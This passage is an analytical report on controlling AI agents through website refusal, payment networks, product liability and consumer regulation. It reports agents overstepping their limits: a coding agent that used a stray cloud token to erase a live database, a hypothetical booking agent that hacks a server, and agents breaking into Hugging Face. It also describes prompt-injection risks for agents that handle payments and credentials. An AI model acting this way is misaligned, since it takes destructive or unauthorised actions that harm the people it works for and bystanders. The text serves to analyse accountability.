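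Amazon couldn't have blocked Muse through robots.txt, because Meta's documentation lists five crawlers but gives no user-agent string for Muse, as Search Engine Journal notes. Meta also says that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". Amazon still identified Muse sessions, but has not explained how. Meta could presumably change whatever Amazon used to identify them, much as Perplexity allegedly updated Comet within a day.

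Muse runs on a cloud computer that Meta assigns to each user, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Comet may not protect it. Amazon could argue that Meta's machines contact Amazon's store directly. Meta could reply that the user is still accessing the store, because she directs the agent and shares the computer with it. The judges left that kind of question open.

| | Comet on a computer | Muse | Stock-ordering agent |
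|---|---|---|---|
| Where the browser runs | The user's computer | A cloud computer that Meta assigns to the user | The builder's server |
| What contacts the website | The user's browser | The assigned cloud computer | The builder's server |
| Who accesses the website under the CFAA | The user, in the Ninth Circuit's preliminary view | Undecided | Undecided, but the builder is at greater risk than Perplexity |

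Amazon's Conditions of Use bind the shopper, who accepted them when she opened her account, but they don't bind Meta merely because it wrote the software. Amazon can refuse the session or suspend her account, but suing customers over an agent's purchase of batteries would be unpopular and hardly worth the cost. A website has a stronger contract claim when the company that runs the software has accepted the terms itself. LinkedIn lost to hiQ under the CFAA over public data, but later won on its user agreement and obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction.

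### Security, competition and open access

Amazon's security argument is strongest where agents handle passwords. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta's published design does store them, but in a separate part of the user's cloud computer. The model receives stand-in tokens, which a component called Sentinel replaces with the real credentials as a request leaves the machine. If this works, text on a malicious page can't make the model reveal a password, because the model never receives one. Such text might still cause Muse to misuse an account that is already open, although Meta says the agent asks for confirmation before sensitive actions.

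Search Engine Journal found no independent checks of Meta's account and no published evidence for Amazon's. Comet is more concerning because it is known to be vulnerable to prompt injection. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* reports that a class action from November 2026 also accuses Comet of sending Perplexity the full address of every page visited, even after users switched off a tracking setting. The plaintiffs have yet to prove this.

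Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. It earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, and an agent that goes straight to a product may never show the customer a sponsored listing. Amazon also has its own shopping agents, and Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to protect them and "bombard" users with advertisements, according to Law360 (2026). The court accepted part of the wider argument, finding that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

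Amazon responds that it holds others only to the standard it follows itself. Its Buy for Me agent, which buys from other companies' websites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out. This standard is fair for identification but less reassuring for refusal, because a small brand that opts out loses some orders, while an assistant that Amazon refuses loses access to one of the largest online stores.

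Civil-liberties groups worried about how a broad reading of the CFAA would affect activities other than shopping. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla supported Perplexity in court. The Knight Institute called the ruling a win for user control and for journalists and researchers who study platforms. If a warning letter were enough to make automated access a federal offence, a company could use one to stop people from collecting their own data or testing whether its prices discriminate.

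Goldman thinks there is no easy answer. Website operators need the power to repel hostile traffic, but they will also claim more power than they need. Separating identification from refusal would help. Lawmakers could require agents that act in private accounts to identify themselves, and let competition authorities decide when a dominant platform may refuse an identified agent. There would then be less reason to disguise agents, but the authorities would need to act before a blocked competitor ran out of money.

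### Where refusal works

An agent is easiest to control when it needs permission from the service it uses. If it misuses a shopkeeper's inbox, the email provider can revoke the agent's token without interrupting her own access. The agent can't regain access by moving to another model or cloud host, because it needs new permission from the same provider.

Websites have less control over an agent that acts through the user's own browser. The website has to detect the agent from its behaviour, which the builder can change. Even if it detects the agent, the website may have no contract with the builder. A small wholesaler probably couldn't do what Amazon did to Muse, and it would have little reason to refuse a customer who orders through an agent.

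Even a provider with full control mainly sees its own part of the task. The wholesaler can refuse an order above a limit, but it doesn't know that the fridge is already full or that the agent has just ordered the same drinks elsewhere. It can prevent such mistakes only if it learns the shopkeeper's instructions, for example through the delegation tokens that South and colleagues propose.

A website can sometimes put pressure on an agent's builder by complaining to the company that supplies the model. For example, Amazon could report an agent built on Claude to Anthropic, whose usage policy prohibits violating other platforms' terms. This would help little against Meta, which develops its own models and would be judging a complaint against itself.

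## Payment networks as a control on agents that spend money

A wholesaler sees only its own orders, but every card payment the stock-ordering agent makes passes through the shop's bank and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. Either can stop a payment before any money moves, whichever model or cloud host the builder uses. They can limit how much an agent spends and where, but they can rarely tell whether a purchase makes sense.

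### One purchase from instruction to settlement

Visa's service for agents, Intelligent Commerce, includes the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants recognise agents that Visa has approved. Suppose the ten-person company joins the service and the shop's business card is eligible. A purchase then works as follows:

1. The company obtains Visa's approval. Visa requires agent providers to pass certification and add their agents to its registry. A small builder can instead join through an "agent enabler", which deals with Visa for several builders and submits each one's legal name, website and a business identifier such as a VAT number.
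2. The shopkeeper adds her card. Visa replaces the card number with a token that only this agent can use. Her bank may send her a one-time code, and she sets up a passkey, a login credential stored on her device.
3. She uses the passkey to approve a purchase instruction. According to Cybersource's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide*, from Visa's payment-processing subsidiary, an instruction must contain a description, an expiry time and an amount above which the system declines the purchase. It can also name a merchant and a quantity, or repeat weekly.
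4. The agent puts together a €280 order and requests a payment credential for that amount and that wholesaler. Visa checks the request against her instruction.
5. The scaffolding enters the credential at the wholesaler's checkout. The wholesaler can check the agent's signature, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains.
6. The wholesaler's payment processor sends an authorisation request through Visa to the shop's bank. Visa compares it with the credential request, and the bank approves or declines it.
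7. The bank pays the wholesaler through the network, usually within a few days, and charges the shop.

| Party | What it can see | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Agent builder | The shopkeeper's goal and everything the scaffolding handles | Any purchase, before it starts |
| Wholesaler | Items, price, delivery address and the agent's signature | The order |
| Card network | The builder's identity, the instruction's limits, the merchant and the amount | The credential, the payment or the builder's membership |
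| Shop's bank | The cardholder, merchant, amount and account history, and possibly that an agent is involved | The token or the payment |

In Cybersource's version, the agent may leave product details out of its request for a credential. The network can then reject a €400 order, but it can't check whether a €280 order is for lemonade or motor oil. Visa also says it needs a way to match the merchant the agent names with the merchant in the later authorisation request. Without a reliable match, a dishonest agent could name one seller and pay another.

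A builder can avoid enrolling its agent with a payment network by having the agent enter an ordinary card number at checkout. The bank then sees a normal online purchase and can apply only its usual fraud checks. Enrolment is therefore voluntary unless merchants or banks begin to refuse agents that aren't enrolled.

### Other payment protocols

Mastercard's Agent Pay also gives approved agents tokens, which fit the card fields on existing checkout pages so that merchants need to change little. Eco, a payments company, describes a system in which the customer sets per-purchase and monthly limits, the allowed types of merchant and an expiry date. The customer can withdraw the agent's permission in their bank's app, and the next payment attempt will fail.

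The Agentic Commerce Protocol, developed by OpenAI and Stripe, gives the agent less freedom. After the customer chooses an item in ChatGPT, OpenAI sets a maximum charge and an expiry time, according to OpenAI's *Key concepts*. The payment processor then returns a single-use token. A sample request in the protocol's *Delegate payment* also ties the token to one merchant and one checkout session. The protocol lets merchants refuse particular agents or transactions. This design suits customers who are present to choose each purchase, but not those who want an agent to buy unattended, such as a shopkeeper restocking a fridge overnight.

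*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles purchases an agent makes in the customer's absence. The customer signs an "open mandate" containing her limits and the agent's public key. When the agent has put together an order within those limits, it signs a "closed mandate" for that order. The merchant checks the items against her limits, and the company that holds her payment details checks the payment. Both must run these checks in ordinary code, not through a language model, because the protocol's designers treat the agent itself as a potential attacker.

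But the agent drafts the mandate from its own understanding of her request. If it writes "50 cases" when she wanted 50 bottles, she has to notice the mistake before signing. AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until the merchant has rejected the previous one, so that the agent can't buy the same thing twice. A compromised agent could break that rule. The company holding the payment details is better placed to enforce it than any single merchant, because it handles payments to all of them.

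### How much agents spend this way

Visa and Mastercard both handle live agent payments, but on a very small scale. In late 2025, Visa counted hundreds of controlled, real-world purchases. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double within months. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that volumes remain low, although purchases between businesses look promising. For comparison, Visa's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) gives a total of 66 billion transactions of all kinds in one quarter.

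The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026) reports that Mastercard's chief executive called the numbers not yet significant but growing every week. Shop Pay, the checkout service of the e-commerce company Shopify, already uses Agent Pay. Stripe launched the OpenAI protocol with a checkout inside ChatGPT, but there seems to be no public count of purchases through that protocol or AP2.

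Over 175 card issuers in 45 markets have joined Visa's testing programme, according to Visa (2026), and more than 140 merchants, processors and other companies joined a new part of it in November.

Visa (2026) also tested how well models shop. It gave 22 models three attempts at each of 15 tasks, such as finding a television for a customer who mentioned only some of her needs. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, and 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. About 23% of all runs therefore ended in a purchase that was unsuitable or insufficiently researched. The test didn't include checkout or payment, and Visa sells services meant to increase trust in agents. Still, a spending limit wouldn't stop an agent from buying an unsuitable television at a price the customer had agreed to pay.

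### Identity checks and customer authentication

Anti-money-laundering law requires banks and payment processors to run know-your-customer checks and report suspicious transactions. The shop's bank checks the shop, and the wholesaler's processor checks the wholesaler. Neither has to check the ten-person company, because it isn't their customer. If the company collected money from shops and paid wholesalers itself, it might need a payment licence in Europe or have to register as a money transmitter in the United States. It would then have to check the shops, although European law exempts some commercial agents that act only for the buyer.

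In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive generally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments. The customer must prove her identity with two of three kinds of evidence: something she knows, something she has, or a physical feature such as a fingerprint. A passkey stored on her phone and unlocked with her fingerprint can supply two kinds. For an online payment, the authentication code must also be specific to the amount and the payee. But if she authorizes an agent on Monday to buy "up to €300 of drinks", her approval is not specific to the amount or payee of the €280 payment the agent makes to a wholesaler on Thursday.

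Banks can skip authentication for some payments. Payments of up to €30 may qualify until they total €100 or number five since the customer last authenticated. A shopkeeper can also ask her bank to add her usual wholesaler to a list of trusted payees. A separate exemption covers secure payment processes available only to businesses. These exemptions work well for repeat orders, but an agent that looks for the cheapest seller each week would often have to ask the shopkeeper to authenticate.

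Alternatively, the wholesaler could charge the buyer's card under a mandate she authenticated at the start, since European law generally does not require authentication for each charge a payee initiates. This works if the wholesaler manages a regular order, but it is less clear whether it works if the buyer's own agent decides when to buy and how much.

### Who pays for 48 unwanted cases

Suppose the shop hasn't enrolled its agent with Visa and has given it the number of a business payment card. The wholesaler is on the bank's trusted list, and the €300 limit exists only in the model's instructions. The shopkeeper needs two cases of lemonade, but the agent confuses bottles with cases and orders 50 cases at €24 each, €1,200 in total. The wholesaler delivers them, and the shopkeeper asks her bank for a refund.

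The bank first asks whether the shop authorised the payment. The directive counts a payment as authorised if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. The shopkeeper can argue that she never consented to €1,200, but the bank can reply that she deliberately gave the agent the card and never told the bank about the limit. The bank has the stronger argument, though courts have not settled the question for AI agents.

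She has no grounds for a chargeback, in which the card network's rules make the merchant return the money. These rules cover problems such as fraud, missing deliveries and goods that don't match their description, but the wholesaler delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

The shop therefore bears the loss at first. It has paid €1,152 for 48 cases it didn't want, and will get the money back only if the wholesaler accepts a return or the ten-person company has to compensate it. If she had enrolled the agent with Visa and set a €300 limit, the system should have refused to issue the credential.

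The answer changes if a thief gains control of the agent's card credential. The table compares the likely results for businesses and consumers.

| Account | The agent orders too much | A thief uses the credential |
|---|---|---|
| EU business | The shop pays | The bank normally refunds the shop, but their contract can weaken this protection |
| EU consumer | The bank probably owes nothing, but she can usually return online purchases within 14 days | The bank refunds all but €50 at most, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence |
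| US business | The shop pays | A $50 limit normally applies to credit cards; debit cards depend mainly on the contract and card network rules |
| US consumer | She probably pays, unless the seller accepts a return | At most $50 on a credit card; on a debit card, $50 if she reports the theft within two business days, and more if she waits |

European banks can ask business customers to give up several protections, including the rules on who must prove that a payment was authorised. Member states may require banks to treat a business like a consumer if it has fewer than ten staff and annual turnover of no more than €2 million. The shop might qualify, but the ten-person company is too large.

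In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one made by another person without the consumer's authority and without benefit to her. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if it was made by someone to whom she gave her card or code, unless she had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. If a court treats an agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did with Comet, the consumer has made the transfer herself. If the court attributes the transfer to the builder, the exclusion applies because she gave the builder access. Either way, she probably can't use the Act to recover the cost of an agent's mistake.

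Prompt injection is a harder case. Suppose a criminal hides text in an email that makes the agent send him money. The consumer gave access only to the agent, and US rules count a transfer as unauthorised if someone used fraud to obtain her means of access. But a bank could argue that the rule doesn't apply because the criminal never obtained her card details and only caused the agent to use them, although the result is much the same for the victim.

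Signed mandates would provide better evidence in such disputes. If a customer never approved an order, AP2 suggests comparing the transaction with the signed mandate, which could show that the agent exceeded its authority. The protocol leaves each network to decide who then bears the loss. OpenAI and Stripe leave chargebacks with the merchant and its processor, according to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*. Merchants therefore have a reason to prefer authenticated purchases. Cybersource says a passkey payment may qualify for a "liability shift", which usually moves fraud losses to the card's issuer.

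### Earlier uses of payment refusals

Payment companies have often blocked merchants for reasons other than fraud, sometimes under government pressure. In December 2010, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks after it published American diplomatic cables. No court had convicted WikiLeaks of a crime. WikiLeaks said it lost 95% of its revenue, and in October 2011 it suspended publishing to focus on raising money. It also began to accept bitcoin. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered a local processor to restore payments, but the ruling came more than two years after the block and relied on a contract in one country.

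*Backpage v. Dart* (2015) dealt more directly with official pressure on payment networks. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried ads for sex. Both did so within days. A federal appeals court held that Dart had probably violated the First Amendment by threatening the companies, and ordered him to stop. The cutoff affected lawful ads as well as illegal ones, and Backpage found other ways to take money. Its chief executive later admitted laundering the site's revenue.

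Operation Choke Point, which the US Justice Department began in 2013, targeted fraudulent merchants through their banks. One bank, Four Oaks, paid $1.2 million in 2014 to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud by merchants using its payment services. This approach could work against scams because a bank can see when unusual numbers of customers reverse payments. But a banking regulator had also published a list of high-risk businesses that included gun sellers, and critics said banks were closing the accounts of lawful companies to avoid trouble. These companies often had not been charged with anything and had no formal way to appeal. The Justice Department confirmed in 2017 that the operation had ended.

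In July 2025 payment companies pressured the game stores Steam and itch.io after an Australian campaign group objected to games depicting sexual violence. Steam removed some adult games. Itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, so creators of lawful games lost visibility before anyone had made a decision about their particular games. Mastercard said it had not required the restrictions. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that processors had cited a Mastercard rule about brand damage. Creators couldn't easily tell which company had made the decision or where to appeal.

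These cases support Mann's view that payment companies are effective control points, since merchants quickly changed their behaviour or lost income. They also suggest that this power is safest when a company uses it to refuse a single transaction under a limit the customer has set. Removing a builder from a network's registry does far more damage, because it stops every shop's agent at once. If the builder joined through an agent enabler, removing the enabler could also cut off builders that had done nothing wrong.

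A builder may have little protection against such a decision. Backpage could rely on free speech because it published advertisements, but a company whose agent buys drinks probably couldn't. Lawmakers could require networks to give reasons and offer an appeal before they remove a builder, and allow immediate suspension only for active fraud, where a delay costs customers money.

### Harm without a card payment

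Many harmful actions by agents involve no payment. A recruitment agent can reject applicants unfairly, and an agent with a command line can break into a company's computers without buying anything. The builder usually pays for a model and a server, but the bank sees these as ordinary software expenses.

Agents can also pay without a card network by using stablecoins, digital tokens that the issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary currency, usually one dollar. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, developed a protocol called x402 for these payments. When an agent sends a request, the server replies with a price, and the agent signs a stablecoin payment and sends the request again. No bank has to approve the payment. MarketBeat, an investment site, warns that payments between agents could reduce Visa's payment volume and fees. Visa's developer tools already support payment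 flows that start with "402 Payment Required", the same web code that x402 uses.

American and European regulators mainly supervise the companies that issue or handle stablecoins, not the agents that spend them. In the US, the GENIUS Act of 2025 requires issuers to follow anti-money-laundering rules and be able to freeze or block tokens. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation requires issuers of tokens tied to one currency to be licensed banks or electronic money institutions. Exchanges and wallet companies also need authorisation, and a separate EU regulation requires them to send payer and recipient information with each transfer.

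When two agents pay each other from wallets whose keys they control, these identity checks may not apply, because no exchange or wallet company handles the payment. The token issuer can see the addresses and the amount on a public blockchain, but not what the agent bought. It can freeze the tokens if someone reports a theft, but by then the recipient may have moved them or exchanged them for a currency that nobody can freeze.

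Refund rights are also weaker when an agent pays in stablecoins. In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating some stablecoin accounts as covered by the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, but it withdrew the proposal that May. The European Banking Authority considers some stablecoin transfers by crypto companies to be payment services, which could make parts of EU payment law apply to them. This doesn't help a shop whose agent controls a wallet directly. If the agent sends €1,200 in tokens to the wrong address, the shop has no card issuer to ask for a chargeback.

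## Product liability, negligence and consumer law as routes to deployers

The general laws that courts and consumer regulators apply have no compute threshold, so they reach agent builders and deployers that the frontier-model laws leave out. A shop that can't reverse a payment, for example, can still sue. These laws work best when an agent injures someone. They are weaker when it causes only financial loss, and of little use when the company at fault can't pay.

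### Defects and carelessness

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product, however careful it was. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Negligence depends on the defendant's conduct and applies to anyone, including a product's user. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused a kind of harm it could have foreseen. Most European countries have comparable fault-based rules.

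Suppose the ten-person company extends its stock-ordering agent to fill home-delivery orders and pick a substitute when an item runs out. A customer has told the shop about her nut allergy. The agent replaces her usual biscuits with hazelnut ones, and she ends up in hospital.

| | Strict liability under the new EU directive | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Liable if its model was defective and made the agent defective | Liable if it failed to fix or warn of a danger it should have known about |
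| Agent builder | Liable if the agent was less safe than people may expect | Liable if it released the feature without adequate tests or an allergy check |
| Shop (deployer) | Liable only if it substantially modified the agent | Liable if it carelessly let the agent choose food for customers with allergies |

The shop also delivered the wrong biscuits, so a contract claim may be simpler than either of these. All the defendants can argue that she should have read the packet, which could reduce her compensation.

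### Agents as products in EU law

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules and covers products placed on the market on or after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the directive also counts providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The ten-person company therefore can't avoid liability by calling its agent a service.

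Information is not a product under the directive, which could exclude some agents' mistakes. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. If the agent had only told the customer that the biscuits were free of nuts, its builder could cite that case. An agent that picks the biscuits itself looks much more like a malfunctioning machine, so the exclusion is less likely to apply.

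The rented model is probably a component of the agent, since the directive's definition includes intangible items and digital services that a product needs in order to work. If a defective model makes the agent defective, the developer and the builder are each liable to the customer for the full damages, so she can collect from whichever can pay.

The model's developer has a defence if the defect came from the agent's design or the builder's instructions, so it should win if the scaffolding never sent the allergy note to the model. If the model received the note and overlooked it, the customer has a better case, but the developer can reply that all language models sometimes overlook text and that a sensible builder would check allergies in ordinary code. A court might well accept this, particularly if the developer's documentation warned of the problem.

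The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption doesn't protect a company that releases an open-weight model as part of its business. An agent builder that uses an exempt model in a commercial product is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own work.

A deployer can become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. The directive uses product safety law's test of what is "substantial". Where that law has no test, a change is substantial if it affects the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A deployer that only chose a spending limit in the settings wouldn't meet this test, but one that took an agent sold for buying stock and connected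 it to customers' grocery orders might, unless the builder had authorised the connection.

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect was caused by software, an update or a missing safety update that was still within their control. Agent builders can nearly always update their products, so they can still be liable for later changes in behaviour, which the AI Act's reassessment rules address only for high-risk systems. If the developer replaces the model behind its API and a shop's agent begins to overlook allergies, the builder can't defend itself by showing that the agent worked when the shop bought it.

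Contracts can't take away an injured person's rights under the directive. One large provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Such a clause can decide which company ultimately pays, but an injured person can still claim against the provider.

### Losses the directive excludes

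Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work. According to the recitals, financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't give rise to a claim by themselves.

| What an agent does | Covered? | Reason |
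|---|---|---|
| Sends hazelnut biscuits to a customer with a nut allergy | Yes, if the agent is defective | Personal injury |
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, if the agent is defective | Private data |
| Orders 48 unwanted cases of lemonade for a shop | No | Purely financial loss |
| Rejects older job applicants | No | Discrimination without another covered harm |
| Deletes a company's database | No | A company's work data |

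These exclusions matter a great deal for agents because much of their current work is office work. Hennis gives the example of a sales team whose agent wrongly merges two customer records and loses one customer's history. The business would have no claim under the directive, so it would have to rely on its contract or national fault-based law.

### Proving what the agent did

The customer with the allergy can't tell whether the model, the scaffolding or the shop's records failed. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

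Courts also presume that the defect caused the damage when the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective, that the defect likely caused the damage, or both. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Missing logs are a weakness in this scheme. The EU's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, so the builder of an ordinary agent may keep no record of what the model received. If the builder has no record to disclose, it is unclear whether a court could treat that as a refusal. The claimant could still rely on the presumption for complex cases. Running the agent again would prove little, because the same model may choose different biscuits and the developer may have withdrawn the version she used. Builders have their own reason to keep logs, which could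 show that the shop had entered the wrong allergy.

The directive takes effect through national law, which EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to adopt. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. National laws will still differ after every country has complied. Each country decides whether claimants can recover for pain and suffering, and can choose, under certain conditions, to remove the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would help builders with failures that appear only when several companies' systems interact.

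Claimants who must prove fault get no similar help. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business that loses its data, or an applicant who suspects discrimination, still depends on national rules of proof.

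### Negligence and a deleted database

An incident in late April 2026 involved a separate developer, builder and deployer. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credential problem while working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In a file that had nothing to do with its task, the agent came across a token for PocketOS's cloud account, and with that token it erased the volume where the live database was stored.

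If a car rental business had lost bookings as a result, it could have made a case against PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic. PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could find it. Cursor could perhaps have required approval for destructive commands, and Anthropic could have trained its model more strongly against using credentials that nobody had given it for the task. PocketOS would have been the easiest to sue, because it had a contract with its customers and controlled its own files. Anthropic would have been the hardest, because courts in many countries reject negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties with no contract or other close relationship.

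PocketOS could try to recover the money from its suppliers, but their terms cap their liability. Negligence law may therefore leave much of the loss with the deployer, even when the developer or builder was better placed to prevent it.

Foreseeability also causes difficulty. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* retells a scenario from a working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. A user tells her agent to book a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's information. Nobody told the agent to hack anything, but a defendant can be liable if the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact way it happened was not.

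The defence that nobody expects an agent to break into computers, plausible a few years ago, has been much weaker since OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. A builder that gives an agent a command line and unrestricted internet access should now expect a court to ask what it did to prevent a break-in.

In agency law, an agent is normally a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and the principal is responsible for what the agent does within its authority. These rules may not cover an AI agent, which isn't a legal person and so can't be sued or owe anyone a duty. Some scholars propose treating it like an employee. A shop that deployed an AI agent would then be liable for the agent's wrongful acts in the course of its work, even if the shop had chosen and supervised it carefully. Under ordinary negligence, a careful shop would not be liable.

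In most American states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act expressly recognises contracts made by software, even if no person reviewed the terms. A shop therefore can't refuse to pay for lemonade merely because its AI agent, not a person, decided to buy it.

### Three cases at different stages

The best-known North American cases each involve a different kind of defendant, and only one ended in a final decision.

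The defendant in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* was a deployer. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after booking. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own words. According to The Business Times, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024, calling it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but few companies are likely to repeat the airline's argument.

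In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued a supplier of recruitment software for discrimination. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software, and none hired him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that it wasn't the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the discrimination claims continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the traditional legal sense, because the employers had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to it.

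In May 2025 the judge also gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim as a group. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Neither ruling found that the software discriminated, but the builder of a recruitment agent can't assume that only the employer will face claims over the agent's rankings. The theory also covers discrimination, which the EU's product liability directive excludes.

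*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested product liability. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

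The judge also let a claim continue against Google as an alleged component maker, on the basis that it had helped integrate its models into the app. That theory could reach developers that sell access to their models, but only if other courts accept it and the developer did more than provide standard API access. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the boy's death.

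### Blaming the AI

California has ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. All three companies in the allergy case would fit this description, regardless of their size or how much compute anyone used.

AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new basis for liability. The customer would still have to prove a defect or negligence, and the defendants could still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame one another. A builder barred from arguing that the agent acted on its own could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the agent did, which is nearly the same argument. AB 316's effect will depend on how strictly courts separate the two.

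The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further by creating a federal product liability claim on grounds including defective design and inadequate warnings. The claim would mainly target developers, a term that would probably include agent builders because they design the systems they sell. A deployer would be liable in the same way if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and, like the Remote Access Security Act, will lapse if it hasn't passed by early January 2027.

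Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a narrower bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October 2026. Dickinson Wright explains that it could expose both the companies that build agents and those that run them to civil and criminal liability for hacking by their agents. The bill responds to the problem in Amazon's case against Perplexity that existing hacking law requires a person to have intentionally accessed a computer.

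### Consumer regulators

Regulators can deal with harms that are too small for anyone to sue over. On 30 October 2026, the four UK regulators in the DRCF, which are responsible for competition and consumers, financial services, personal data and communications, published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). According to Poultney's *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (2026), they hold that organisations that deploy autonomous agents remain responsible for using them lawfully. They also ask businesses to consider how consumers authorise an agent, what commercial interests influence it, who is responsible when it goes wrong and how consumers can put things right, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026).

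The Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) says businesses are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Consumer Law* explains that the rule is the same as for an employee and applies even if another company designed the agent. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses refunds, the shop can't send its customers to the software supplier. The CMA's guidance recommends testing agents, monitoring them regularly and correcting them quickly. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't legally binding, but the CMA can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking the underlying law.

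The other UK regulators take much the same line:

- The Financial Conduct Authority holds a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible even when a third party supplies the AI. It also warns that a company can't avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.
- The data protection regulator expects companies that develop, deploy or integrate consumer agents to show continuing compliance. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data*, promises guidance for spring 2027. One of his colleagues had already said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", a remark quoted by Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, who stresses that the regulator had made enquiries and imposed no penalties.

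Meta's Muse was an early test. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that Meta amended its consumer terms after talks with the consumer authority and agreed to a voluntary monitoring arrangement with the data protection regulator. Both happened around Muse's UK launch, far sooner than a court could have ruled. But Muse was one famous product from a very large company, and the regulators couldn't hold such talks with every ten-person builder.

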